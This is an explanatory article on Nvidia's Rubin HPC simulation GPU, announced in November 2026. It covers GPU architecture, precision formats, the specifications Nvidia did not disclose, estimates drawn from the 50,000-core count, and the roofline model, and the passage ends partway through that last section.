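# Nvidia's Rubin HPC, the GPU for scientific simulation announced in November 2026

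## What do you need to know about GPUs to follow the announcement?

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which means working out the colours of millions of pixels with the same few formulas. Weather models, crash simulations and neural networks also repeat a few formulas over very large sets of numbers, so GPUs suit them. Nvidia, an American company, supplies most of the GPUs in the world's data centres and has designed its recent ones mainly for AI.

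Nvidia announced Rubin HPC in November 2026 at SC26, that year's SC conference, in Chicago. *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026) reports that it is a GPU for simulation and data analysis, due in 2028. HPC stands for high-performance computing, the use of very large computers for that kind of work. SC, short for Supercomputing, began in 1988 and is the main yearly meeting of the people who build and use the world's largest computers. Researchers present papers there, manufacturers show new machines, and the autumn edition of the TOP500, a ranking of the fastest supercomputers, comes out the same week.

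Kampman (2026) emphasized the GPU's core count, which is above 50,000, in the headline *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*. To make sense of that number, readers need some idea of what a CUDA core is and what surrounds it.

### Inside the chip

"CUDA core" is Nvidia's name for one general-purpose arithmetic unit in its GPUs. (CUDA itself is the software programmers use to write for them.) A CUDA core is much smaller than a core in a laptop's main processor, or CPU. A CPU core fetches its own instructions and can run a whole program alone, while a CUDA core does arithmetic, typically multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and relies on the circuits around it for everything else.

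Those circuits and a batch of cores form a streaming multiprocessor, or SM. A large GPU is mostly the same SM repeated many times. Nvidia's current AI-focused GPU, called simply Rubin, has 224 SMs, according to Nvidia's July 2026 post on the Rubin architecture.

A GPU program divides its work into threads, each of which might handle one point in a simulation. According to Nvidia's *Compute Capabilities*, a reference guide for programmers, the SM handles threads in groups of 32 called warps. All the threads in a warp normally carry out the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data. If the program branches ("if this cell is water, do one thing; if it is ice, do another") and threads in the same warp take different branches, the SM runs the branches in turn, leaving part of the warp idle each time. Nvidia's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* advises against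 letting threads in a warp diverge for long stretches. An SM also holds many warps at once, so it can run one while another waits for data.

Each SM has some fast storage of its own. On Rubin this includes 65,536 registers of 32 bits each, which hold the numbers a thread is using right now, and up to 328 kilobytes of shared memory, through which threads can pass values to one another. (The guide lists Rubin as "compute capability 10.7", a label that Nvidia explained when it released version 13.4 of the CUDA software.)

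Besides its CUDA cores, Rubin has 896 tensor cores, four per SM, which multiply small matrices (grids of numbers). Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives four-by-four matrices as an example. Multiplying two of these takes 64 multiplications. A tensor core does the whole job as one operation, while CUDA cores would do it piece by piece. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so tensor cores now account for most of the advertised speed of an AI chip.

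A GPU's circuits are printed on a piece of silicon called a die. The machines that print them can only expose a limited area at a time, so a die has a maximum size, and Rubin's dies are at that limit. To make a bigger GPU, Nvidia puts two dies in one package and joins them with a very fast link, so programmers can treat the pair as a single GPU with 336 billion transistors.

The package also holds the main memory, which is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the dies, where there is room for a very large number of short wires. In the current version, HBM4, each stack has a connection 2,048 bits wide, compared with 64 bits for an ordinary memory module in a desktop computer. At the standard rate of 8 gigabits per second on each wire, one stack delivers about 2 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4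 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims*. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 in stacks 12 chips high, according to Nvidia's architecture post.

Outside the package, data travels between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast GPU-to-GPU connection. The current, sixth generation moves 3 terabytes per second in and out of each GPU. That is fast for a cable or a circuit board, but less than a sixth of the speed at which the same GPU can access its own memory.

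### One step of a heat-flow simulation

Suppose an engineer wants to know how heat spreads through a block of metal. The program cuts the block into small cubes, or cells, stores one temperature for each, and moves time forward in short steps. At every step, each cell's temperature shifts towards those of its six neighbours:

new T = T + r × (sum of the six neighbouring temperatures − 6 × T)

Here r is the rate at which the metal evens out differences in temperature, multiplied by the length of the time step and divided by the square of the cell's width. If r is above one sixth, small errors grow until the results are nonsense. With r at 0.1, a cell at 20 degrees that has five neighbours at 20 and one at 100 moves to 20 + 0.1 × (200 − 120), which is 28 degrees.

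On a GPU, the step starts with each SM copying a small region of the old temperatures from HBM, say 32 cells along each side. It also copies a border one cell thick, since cells at the edge of the region have neighbours outside it. That makes 34 × 34 × 34 values, about 307 kilobytes at 8 bytes each, which just fits in Rubin's shared memory. If neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, a warp can read its 32 values as one continuous run of 256 bytes. Programmers call such reads "coalesced", and Nvidia lists them among its high-priority recommendations.

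Up to 1,024 threads can then do the calculations for the region together, which leaves 32 cells for each thread and about nine additions and multiplications for each cell. The CUDA cores do all of this arithmetic, and the tensor cores go unused because a program written this way has no matrices to multiply.

The threads store the new temperatures in HBM, in a separate array from the old ones, because other regions may still need the old values. If the metal block is too big for one GPU, several GPUs each take a piece of it. Before the next step, each GPU has to send the outermost layer of its piece over NVLink to the GPU that holds the adjoining piece.

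Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory can hold an old and a new temperature for each of 18 billion cells, which would form a cube about 2,600 cells on each side. A full step reads half of the memory and writes the other half, which takes at least 15 milliseconds at Nvidia's current figure of 19.2 terabytes per second. At that rate, a million steps would take a little over four hours. The arithmetic alone would take only about 5 milliseconds per step, so memory speed limits the calculation, and programmers call it memory-bound. Each face of the cube holds only about 55 megabytes of data.

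### FP64, FP32 and FP4

Each temperature above took 8 bytes, or 64 bits. This format is called FP64, or double precision, and is accurate to about 16 decimal digits. "FP" stands for floating point, which means the computer stores a number's digits and its size separately, much as in scientific notation. FP32, or single precision, takes half the space and is accurate to about 7 digits.

Seven digits are enough for a single temperature reading, but they can be too few when a simulation adds small changes many times. A cell at 300 kelvin that warms by 0.00001 kelvin at each step should reach 310 after a million steps. Near 300, however, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 0.00003 apart, so the computer rounds 300.00001 back to 300 at every step, and after a million steps the cell is still at exactly 300. In FP64 the spacing is more than 500 million times finer, and the same sum comes out at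 310 to within a ten-millionth of a degree. Programmers can sometimes avoid the problem in FP32, for example by keeping the small changes in a separate running total, but they then have to rewrite and retest code that may be decades old.

FP4 has only four bits, which allow 16 patterns. In the usual version these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the same values with a minus sign, so a temperature of 300 is out of range. Nvidia's variant, NVFP4, extends the range by giving each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor. It is still far too imprecise for the metal block, but it works well in neural networks, where each result is a sum of thousands of terms and many of the rounding errors cancel out.

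Smaller formats use less memory and need much smaller circuits. Nvidia rates each Rubin GPU at 33 teraflops (trillion operations per second) in FP64, 130 teraflops in FP32 and 35,000 teraflops for training in NVFP4, according to its specification page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of these GPUs. The same chip therefore does about four times as many operations per second in FP32 as in FP64, and roughly a thousand times as many in the four-bit NVFP4.

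The 33 teraflops are native, meaning they come from circuits built for FP64. Nvidia also quotes 200 teraflops for FP64 matrix multiplication, but that figure relies on software that emulates FP64 by combining many lower-precision operations on the tensor cores.

### How simulation differs from AI training

Training a neural network means repeatedly multiplying large, dense matrices, in which nearly every entry matters. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 2 trillion operations but involves only 300 million numbers, including the result, which is more than 6,000 operations per number. The SMs therefore do many calculations on the data they receive, and fetching that data is easy because the entries are stored in neat rows. Low precision is usually good enough. A chip for this work should have as many tensor cores as possible.

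The heat-flow step does nine operations for every two numbers it moves, and it is one of the simpler cases. To simulate the air around an aircraft wing, engineers use cells of different shapes and sizes, packed tightly near the wing and loosely further out, because the space doesn't divide neatly into equal cubes. The program keeps a list of which cells touch which. To update a cell, it looks up the neighbours in the list and then fetches their values from wherever they are in memory. The 32 threads of a warp may need values from 32 distant places, which makes the advice about coalesced reads hard to follow.

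Mathematicians often write such problems as a matrix, with one row and one column for each cell and a non-zero entry wherever one cell affects another. For the metal block, each row would have 18 billion entries, of which at most seven are not zero. In scientific computing, a matrix made up mostly of zeros is called "sparse". The word has a narrower meaning in Nvidia's AI specifications, where it refers to a regular pattern in which two of every four values are zero. Rubin's top figure, 50 petaflops in NVFP4, depends on that pattern, which doesn't help with simulating an aircraft wing.

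The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Nvidia points out in a post on the Vera Rubin platform that the simulation codes with the highest sustained FP64 speeds often spend their time on matrix multiplication, just as AI does. Data movement limits the rest. Memory speed also tends to limit a trained language model when it writes text one word at a time, so faster HBM helps both simulation and AI. Scientists have also begun to combine the two. They run detailed simulations to produce training data, train a neural network as a fast substitute, and then check the results that matter with the full simulation.

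### The Vera Rubin platform

Nvidia sells the Rubin GPU as part of a family of chips named after the American astronomer Vera Rubin. The family's CPU, Vera, has 88 cores and up to 1.5 terabytes of memory. It runs the operating system, prepares data and sends work to the GPUs. A link called NVLink-C2C connects CPU and GPU at up to 1.8 terabytes per second and lets programs treat the memory of both as one pool. A simulation that needs more than the GPU's 288 gigabytes can therefore also use Vera's memory, but that memory delivers at most 1.2 terabytes per second, a sixteenth of the speed of Rubin's HBM.

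Nvidia calls the combination of one Vera and two Rubins a superchip. The NVL72 rack, which is mainly for AI, contains 36 Veras and 72 Rubins, with NVLink switches that let any GPU exchange data with any other. Nvidia offers laboratories a smaller unit, the NVL4, with two Veras and four Rubins. Nvidia (2026) announced in June that manufacturers would build NVL4s into racks of up to 144 GPUs. The other chips in the family handle networking, except for the Groq 3 LPX, a processor that speeds up running AI models.

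These are the main specifications of the current Rubin GPU, the natural yardstick for Rubin HPC:

| Feature | Rubin GPU | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 | Nvidia, architecture post |
| Streaming multiprocessors | 224 | Nvidia, architecture post |
| CUDA cores | 28,672 | TechSpot |
| Tensor cores | 896 | Nvidia, architecture post |
| Memory | 288 GB of HBM4 | Nvidia, specification page |
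| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s (originally 22) | Nvidia, specification page |
| Native FP64 | 33 teraflops | Nvidia, specification page |

Nvidia's specification page and architecture post do not include a CUDA core count, and the one in the table comes from TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores*. It works out at 128 cores per SM, the same as in Hopper, Nvidia's 2022 generation. It also fits the FP32 figure. If each core does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, 28,672 cores reach 130 teraflops at about 2.3 gigahertz, a plausible speed for a chip like this.

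Nvidia recently lowered its figure for Rubin's memory bandwidth. It promised up to 22 terabytes per second when it presented Rubin, and that number is still in its architecture post and much press coverage. In late October 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that the company had edited its specifications. *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian report from PCWPlus, gives the new figures as 19.2 terabytes per second for memory and 3 for NVLink, down from 3.6, with no change in computing speed. For the metal block, the lower memory bandwidth lengthens the shortest possible step from about 13 milliseconds to 15.

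## What did Nvidia announce, and what did it leave out?

Nvidia announced Rubin HPC on its blog on 16 November 2026. *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (Lilly, 2026) reproduces a short social media post about the chip that Nvidia had also published by the following morning. Nvidia presents Rubin HPC as an addition to the Vera Rubin platform, alongside the AI-focused Rubin GPU. Nvidia released several software tools for scientists on the day of the announcement, according to *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026). Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, linked the chip to AI agents that use simulations to test ideas.

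Nvidia gave few hardware details. Rubin HPC will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, "sparse data acceleration", a "balanced design" and seventh-generation NVLink, and Nvidia expects it to be available in 2028. The one performance figure Nvidia gave, apparently only in the social media post, is three times the performance of Blackwell, the GPU generation before Rubin.

### Climate, engineering, genomics and finance

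According to Peddie, Nvidia is aiming the chip at climate, engineering, genomics and finance. A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells and updates them step by step, much like the metal block but with wind, moisture and ice as well as heat. Engineers simulate crashes, airflow and cooling before they build a prototype. A typical genomics job is to find where each of millions of short DNA fragments belongs in a reference genome. Banks estimate risk by recalculating the value of their holdings under thousands of imagined market movements.

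According to TechSpot, Nvidia argues that these jobs tend to fetch a few scattered values from a huge dataset, do a calculation and repeat this an enormous number of times, and that the GPU's cores often sit idle until the data arrives.

That describes the DNA fragments and the aircraft wing well, but it fits some of the other work less well. Many climate models use a regular grid, so they mostly read data in order, as in the metal block, although memory speed still tends to limit them. Some risk calculations put random market movements through a formula, which takes a lot of arithmetic and very little data. A bank running those would gain from the extra cores whether or not Nvidia had improved how the chip handles scattered data.

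Nvidia also named four kinds of routine that it wants to speed up:

- Sparse matrix operations, as in the wing simulation.
- Stencil computations, in which a program updates each cell from a fixed pattern of neighbours. The heat-flow step is one of these.
- Sorting, which means putting records in order, a common step in databases and in genomics.
- Reductions, which combine many numbers into one, such as the total energy in a simulation or its highest temperature.

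Commercial data analysis relies on the same routines, and TechSpot reports that Nvidia is therefore pitching the chip to many industries, not just laboratories.

### Nvidia's wording

Nvidia says the 50,000 cores are "on a single GPU" and calls the number a record. Some reports changed the phrase. Lilly puts the cores on a single processor, and ServerNews' *NVIDIA анонсировала ускоритель Rubin HPC для моделирования и обработки данных* (2026) puts them on one chip. Wedelek (2026), in *Nvidia zapowiada Rubina dla naukowców*, goes further and puts them in one piece of silicon. Nvidia's words don't support that, since today's Rubin is also a single GPU and has two dies. The number is only a minimum, since "more than 50,000" could mean 50,176 or 60,000.

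"Sparse data acceleration" is harder to interpret. Deutscher takes "sparse" in its usual sense of mostly zeros, and gives the example of a telescope image that is mostly empty sky. A chip could save work on such data by skipping the zeros. Peddie instead describes hardware that speeds up access to scattered data, which is closer to the pattern in Nvidia's argument.

Both ideas apply to sparse matrices, because programs normally store only the non-zero entries and then have to fetch the matching values from all over memory. Sorting and stencils generally have no zeros to skip. If the feature helps with those routines too, as ServerNews understands it, it must do something about fetching data. Nvidia hasn't explained how it works.

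Nvidia uses "balanced design" to mean that data movement grows along with computing power, according to TechSpot. Nvidia gave no figure, but the current Rubin allows a rough estimate. Its memory delivers 19.2 terabytes per second to 28,672 cores, or about 0.67 gigabytes per second per core. Rubin HPC would need about 33 terabytes per second to give 50,000 cores the same share. That would only preserve Rubin's present balance, in which the heat-flow step spends about three times as long on memory traffic as it would on arithmetic alone. To keep the cores busier than they are today, Nvidia would have to increase memory speed by a larger percentage than the core count, or waste less of that speed.

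Nvidia named the NVLink generation but didn't give its speed. For the current generation, TechSpot still uses the original figure of 3.6 terabytes per second, while Lilly gives Nvidia's revised figure of 3. Deutscher gives 3.6 terabits, apparently by mistake, since a terabit is an eighth of a terabyte.

The date is just as vague. "2028" could mean anything from about 13 to 25 months after the announcement, and Nvidia may be referring to the first deliveries to a few large customers or to general sale. A year's uncertainty matters to laboratories because they often plan a new machine around the year an old one's service contract ends.

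### Three times the performance of Blackwell

Nvidia did give a speedup figure in the social media post that Lilly reproduced, which includes the words "Delivering 3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell". AiSeek's *NVIDIA Announces Rubin HPC, a GPU with More Than 50,000 CUDA Cores* (2026) reported that the announcement "gives no numerical performance gain", but it was summarising Nvidia's blog post, and may well be right about that post.

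The number isn't very useful, because Nvidia didn't say which Blackwell GPU it meant, which programs it had in mind or what precision they use. Each of these can change the number a great deal.

Blackwell is a family. Its two main data-centre GPUs are the B200 and the later B300, also known as Blackwell Ultra, and Nvidia combines them with CPUs in superchips named GB200 and GB300. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, today's Rubin is four times as fast as GB200 in the 16-bit formats common in AI, but only twice as fast as GB300. A chip with three times the 16-bit speed of GB200 would therefore be slower than Rubin, and one with three times the speed of GB300 would be half as fast again as Rubin. Nvidia probably didn't mean 16-bit speed, given what the chip is for, but other measures vary too. This is roughly what three times Blackwell would come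 to, using Nvidia's published figures for one GPU:

| Measure | Blackwell | Three times Blackwell | Compared with today's Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | about 80 teraflops | 240 teraflops | 1.8 times |
| Native FP64, B200 | about 40 teraflops | 120 teraflops | 3.6 times |
| Native FP64, B300 | about 1.3 teraflops | 4 teraflops | about one eighth |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 24 TB/s | 1.25 times |

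The two FP64 rows are so far apart because Nvidia removed most of the B300's double-precision circuits to make room for low-precision AI arithmetic. Three times the performance would be an excellent result for scientists if the baseline is the B200, but worse than what they can buy now if it is the B300.

The FP32 row best fits the core count. At Rubin's clock speed, a GPU would need about 53,000 CUDA cores to reach 240 teraflops, and Nvidia has promised more than 50,000. Nvidia may therefore have calculated "3x" from the core count. That is a guess, and Nvidia could equally have averaged the results of a set of simulation programs on an early model of the chip. If the guess is right, the figure describes peak arithmetic speed and is a poor guide to the speed of programs that spend their time waiting for memory.

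The last row matters more for those programs. If Rubin HPC had three times Blackwell's memory bandwidth, it would finish the heat-flow step on the 288-gigabyte metal block in 12 milliseconds at best, compared with 15 on Rubin. That would be a modest gain for a chip due in 2028, because Rubin already provides much of the "3x" increase over Blackwell.

Blackwell is a defensible baseline, since many laboratories and companies run it today. But someone buying in 2028 will want to know how Rubin HPC compares with the AI-focused GPUs on sale then, and Nvidia didn't compare it even with the current Rubin.

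Nvidia has been more specific before. Jon Peddie Research's *rubin makes inference a rack probem* quotes an earlier Nvidia claim that the Vera Rubin platform delivers up to ten times as much agentic throughput as Blackwell for the same energy. Nvidia said it had used an internal workload, a "mixture-of-experts" model with 2 trillion parameters, only some of which are active for each piece of text. Outsiders can't rerun an internal workload, and "up to" allows for much smaller gains elsewhere. Still, the earlier claim is about work done per unit of energy on very large language models, whereas Nvidia gave neither a unit nor a type of work for its Rubin HPC claim.

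### The missing specifications

Peddie lists memory, FP64 speed, power and price as undisclosed, and Wedelek adds FP32 speed. TechSpot notes that Nvidia hasn't confirmed the physical layout either, and press coverage gives no manufacturing process. No further specifications seem to have come out between 17 November and early December. A buyer would want each of these for a different reason:

- Memory capacity sets the size of the largest problem that fits on one GPU.
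- Memory bandwidth sets the speed of memory-bound programs.
- FP64 speed tells a laboratory whether its existing double-precision code will run fast without a rewrite.
- Power determines how many GPUs a building can supply and cool. Each kilowatt that a GPU draws around the clock for five years adds almost 44,000 kilowatt-hours to the electricity bill.
- Price determines how many GPUs a fixed grant will buy, and whether a larger number of ordinary Rubins would do the same work for less.
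- Die layout affects programs whose SMs share a lot of data, because data takes longer to cross from one die to another than to move within one.
- The manufacturing process gives an early idea of clock speed and power use. It also hints at supply, since a chip that needs the same production lines as Nvidia's AI GPUs has to compete with them for space.

Of the missing details, the announcement offers indirect evidence only about the layout, and that evidence is mixed. Kampman infers from the core count that the chip has four dies, but TechSpot notes that the picture Nvidia released doesn't appear to show a multi-die design. Promotional pictures of unfinished chips are weak evidence of the final design.

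Nvidia may have left out many of the details simply because the chip is at least a year away and plans at that stage often change. It had lowered its figures for Rubin's memory and NVLink only weeks before the announcement, and TechSpot mentions reports that it has also scaled back Rubin Ultra, originally planned as a four-die GPU. Having just revised one set of figures, Nvidia has good reason not to publish another early. Memory bandwidth also depends on what HBM makers can deliver in 2028, which Nvidia doesn't fully control.

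This explains the missing FP64 figure less well. Nvidia might not know the final clock speed yet, but it has probably decided roughly how much of the chip to devote to double-precision circuits, because engineers settle that early in a design. It could have said that Rubin HPC would have more of these circuits than Rubin without giving a figure in teraflops.

Nvidia also knows that its scientific customers care about native double precision (FP64). In a June 2026 press release, republished by Design & Reuse, it promoted the existing Vera Rubin platform to them by promising "native FP64 capabilities to accelerate simulations that need the highest accuracy". Five months later it announced Rubin HPC, a GPU specifically for simulation, without saying whether the chip would devote more silicon to native FP64. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in supercomputer GPUs, was at the same conference promoting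 a GPU with far stronger double-precision performance, according to TechSpot.

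## What does a count of 50,000 cores tell us about the chip?

If Nvidia keeps Rubin's 128 CUDA cores per SM, a chip with 50,000 cores would need at least 391 SMs. Rubin has 224 SMs, so the new chip would have about 74% more cores, a figure TechSpot also calculated. Nvidia normally builds SMs in pairs, so the smallest likely count is 392 SMs, or 50,176 cores.

Each of Rubin's two dies has 112 working SMs and is as large as lithography machines can print. To reach 50,000 cores, Nvidia therefore has to put more dies in the package or fit more cores on each die.

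| Dies in the package | SMs needed on each die | Compared with a Rubin die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 391 | 3.5 times as many |
| 2 | 196 | 75% more |
| 3 | 131 | 17% more |
| 4 | 98 | 12.5% fewer |

Three Rubin dies would have 43,008 cores, which is too few. Four would have 57,344, and about 87% of them would have to work.

That is a normal margin. Almost every large die has a few defects, so Nvidia designs its GPUs with spare SMs and switches off the bad ones. The H100, its main GPU of 2022, uses 132 of the 144 SMs in the design. The A100 of 2020 uses 108 of 128, or 84%. Rubin's count of 224 SMs may already exclude some spares, in which case four dies would have even more room.

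Nvidia's picture of Rubin HPC doesn't appear to show several dies, but it is probably simplified. A single die would have to hold three and a half times as many cores as a Rubin die, far more than any manufacturing process due by 2028 could fit.

### Four dies, and what happened to Rubin Ultra

The four-die layout that Kampman infers has a precedent in Nvidia's plans. Rubin Ultra, the 2027 follow-up to Rubin, was originally going to have four maximum-size dies and 16 stacks of HBM4 holding 1 terabyte in total, according to Wccftech, a hardware news site. With Rubin's dies, that design would have had 57,344 CUDA cores, so Rubin HPC's core count might not have been a record if Nvidia had kept to that plan.

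Packaging is the hard part. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses a method called CoWoS-L, which places dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin base and connects them through small pieces of silicon inside the base. Without the memory, four maximum-size dies cover about 34 square centimetres, three quarters of the area of a credit card. A package this large can warp because its materials expand by different amounts as they heat up, and Wccftech names warping as a likely reason for a change of plan. A package that fails at this stage can waste four good dies and 16 memory stacks.

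Reports of a smaller Rubin Ultra began in the spring. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which had found that production planning still assumed two dies. At the end of June, Shilov's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version over "manufacturing execution concerns". Analysts cited by Wccftech see this as a move from one big package to several smaller ones on a circuit board, not as a sign of weak demand. Each package would have half the computing power of the original design, but a board could still hold the same number of dies.

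James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, reported that, in addition to the troubles with the package, a problem with a large circuit board had delayed the rack. Nvidia replied in July that "our roadmap is intact", according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. That statement is too general to settle how many dies Rubin Ultra will have.

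If the reports are right, they make a four-die Rubin HPC less likely but don't rule it out. TSMC has at least another year to improve its packaging. Nvidia would probably also need far fewer of these chips than AI GPUs, so it could discard a larger share of them.

Nvidia says the cores are "on a single GPU", and it currently counts each package as one GPU. Two ordinary two-die packages on one board would easily reach 50,000 cores, but by that count they would be two GPUs. Nvidia has not always counted this way. In 2025 it named the planned Rubin rack NVL144, counting each die as a GPU, and it later renamed the same rack NVL72, counting packages.

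### Ways to manage with fewer dies

Nvidia could remove some or all of the tensor cores. A chip without them also wouldn't need the 256 kilobytes of memory that each SM in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has reserved for them since Blackwell. Nvidia would have to keep the CUDA cores, registers and shared memory. To fit 196 SMs in the space that now holds 112, it would have to shrink each SM by about 43%. Nvidia hasn't published how much of an SM the tensor cores take up, so outsiders can't say whether removing them would be enough.

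Removing every tensor core would also hurt scientists, because Nvidia's software for emulated FP64 and the neural networks that some laboratories use alongside their simulations both run on tensor cores. A partial cut seems more plausible, and it would be enough for a three-die package, where each SM would need to shrink by only about 15%.

A denser manufacturing process would help only modestly. According to TrendForce, Nvidia plans to make Rubin Ultra on N3P, a version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process. TSMC advertises its next process, N2, as about 15% denser than an earlier 3-nanometre version. With the full 15%, a Rubin-sized die would hold 128 SMs, and three such dies would have 49,152 cores, just short of the target. Two dies would need an increase in density of about 75%. Nvidia also presents Rubin HPC as part of the Vera Rubin platform, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it uses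 the same process as Rubin.

Nvidia could instead put more cores in each SM. With 256 per SM, 50,000 cores would need 196 SMs, fewer than Rubin has today. This would save space if the extra cores shared the existing registers and shared memory, but keeping them busy would be harder. An SM has four schedulers, and each can start one instruction for one 32-thread warp per clock cycle. Together they can supply at most 128 cores, the number in each SM today.

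In Nvidia's Kepler GPUs of 2012, each SM had 192 cores, more than its four schedulers could easily keep busy. To use all the cores, a scheduler sometimes had to find two instructions in the same warp that didn't depend on each other, and often it couldn't. Nvidia cut the number of cores per SM to 128 in its Maxwell GPUs of 2014, and said the smaller SM delivered about 90% of the old one's performance.

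These changes can also be combined. On N2, for instance, two dies could hold 50,000 cores if Nvidia removed about a third of the circuits from each SM.

Nvidia's target market is another reason to expect a new die. Four unmodified Rubin dies with a total of 391 working SMs would have 1,564 tensor cores, compared with Rubin's 896. Such a chip would be close to the original Rubin Ultra, and Nvidia would surely want to sell it to AI companies. Nvidia is instead presenting Rubin HPC as a chip for simulation and data processing, so it has probably changed the die, whether the package holds two, three or four.

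### Why core counts are hard to compare

Rubin has eight times as many CUDA cores as the P100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of 2016, but only four times as many SMs. These are the main GPUs in between:

| GPU | Year | SMs | CUDA cores per SM | CUDA cores | Peak FP32 (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 56 | 64 | 3,584 | 10.6 |
| V100 | 2017 | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 15.7 |
| A100 | 2020 | 108 | 64 | 6,912 | 19.5 |
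| H100 | 2022 | 132 | 128 | 16,896 | 67 |
| B200 | 2024 | 148 | 128 | 18,944 | about 80 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 224 | 128 | 28,672 | 130 |

Apart from TechSpot's core count for Rubin, these are Nvidia's figures or follow from the number of SMs that the chip reports to software.

The biggest jump came in 2022, when Nvidia doubled the number of cores in each SM. The H100 had 144% more cores than the A100 but only 22% more SMs. Each SM could still hold at most 2,048 threads and had the same number of registers as before. The H100 could therefore do much more arithmetic at once, but it had only 22% more registers in total to hold the numbers being processed.

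Other changes don't appear in the core count. The V100 introduced tensor cores. It also gave each SM separate circuits for whole-number arithmetic, which programs constantly use to work out where their data is in memory, so those calculations no longer competed with the simulation's own arithmetic. The B200 was the first of these GPUs to have two dies. Rubin computes FP32 exponentials twice as fast as Blackwell, according to Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia made that change for language models, but it could also speed up a combustion simulation, because the rate of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on temperature. The circuits that compute exponentials aren't CUDA cores, and neither are the ones for FP64.

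A GPU's core count can rise much more than its speed. In 2020 Nvidia doubled the CUDA cores per SM in its gaming GPUs by letting the whole-number circuits do FP32 arithmetic as well. The RTX 3080 had twice as many CUDA cores as the RTX 2080 Ti, 8,704 against 4,352, but ran games only about 30% faster. Half its cores had to stop doing FP32 arithmetic whenever a game needed whole-number arithmetic.

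If Nvidia changes the SM again for Rubin HPC, "74% more cores" may be a poor guide to how much faster the chip is than Rubin.

### An estimate of peak speed

The usual formula for a GPU's peak FP32 speed is:

peak speed = CUDA cores × 2 × clock rate

The formula includes a 2 because a core can do one multiplication and one addition in each tick. For the A100, which has a top clock rate of 1.41 gigahertz, it gives 6,912 × 2 × 1.41 billion, or 19.5 teraflops, which matches the figure Nvidia advertises. Nvidia doesn't list a clock rate on Rubin's specification page, but the chip's 130 teraflops imply a rate of 2.27 gigahertz.

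If Rubin HPC has 50,000 cores and runs at 2.27 gigahertz, its peak FP32 speed will be about 227 teraflops. The clock rate is an assumption, and each change of 0.1 gigahertz changes the result by 10 teraflops. The chip would need to run at 2.4 gigahertz to reach 240 teraflops, three times Blackwell's FP32 speed.

The real clock rate could well be lower. Raising the clock rate usually means raising the voltage too, so power use climbs faster than speed. With a fixed power limit, a designer can often get more total work from many slower cores than from fewer fast ones. The A100 had 35% more SMs than the V100 but ran at 1.41 gigahertz instead of 1.53. At 1.8 gigahertz, 50,000 cores would reach 180 teraflops, only 38% more than Rubin.

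Even with the right clock rate, few programs come near the peak given by the formula. Reaching it requires every core to do a multiplication and an addition at every tick, but ordinary code contains many other steps. To update one cell of the metal block, a core needs five additions to sum the six neighbours, then two combined steps, one to subtract six times the old temperature and one to multiply by r and add the result to the old temperature. These seven instructions do nine operations, when they could have done 14. The program therefore can't exceed 64% of the peak, or about 146 of the 227 teraflops, even if data arrives instantly. In practice it would be much slower because it is memory-bound.

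A program also needs enough threads to occupy the cores. At 2,048 threads per SM, 391 SMs can hold about 800,000 threads at once. Suppose a regional weather model divides its area into a grid of 500 by 500 columns of air and assigns one thread to each column. It would use 250,000 threads, less than a third of what the chip can hold. Rubin could already hold more than that, so the model might gain little from the extra SMs unless programmers divided the columns into smaller pieces.

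More cores speed up only the part of a program that uses them. If a simulation spends 70% of its time on arithmetic that scales perfectly with the number of cores, and 30% on reading files, exchanging data and running code on the CPU, 74% more cores at the same clock rate would make the whole run about 43% faster.

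## Why do simulations leave GPU cores idle, and could this chip change that?

Most simulations do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so the cores finish quickly and wait for more data. Programmers measure this by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program does per byte moved to or from main memory. For each cell, the heat-flow step does nine operations and moves 16 bytes to read the old temperature and write the new one, so its intensity is 9 ÷ 16, or about 0.56.

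### The roofline model

In 2009 Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson, computer scientists at Berkeley, published a simple way to turn that number into a speed limit:

speed limit = the smaller of peak arithmetic speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph, which plots the limit on a program's speed against its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved to or from memory. The limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat. Programs under the slope are memory-bound, and those under the flat part are limited by the chip's arithmetic speed.

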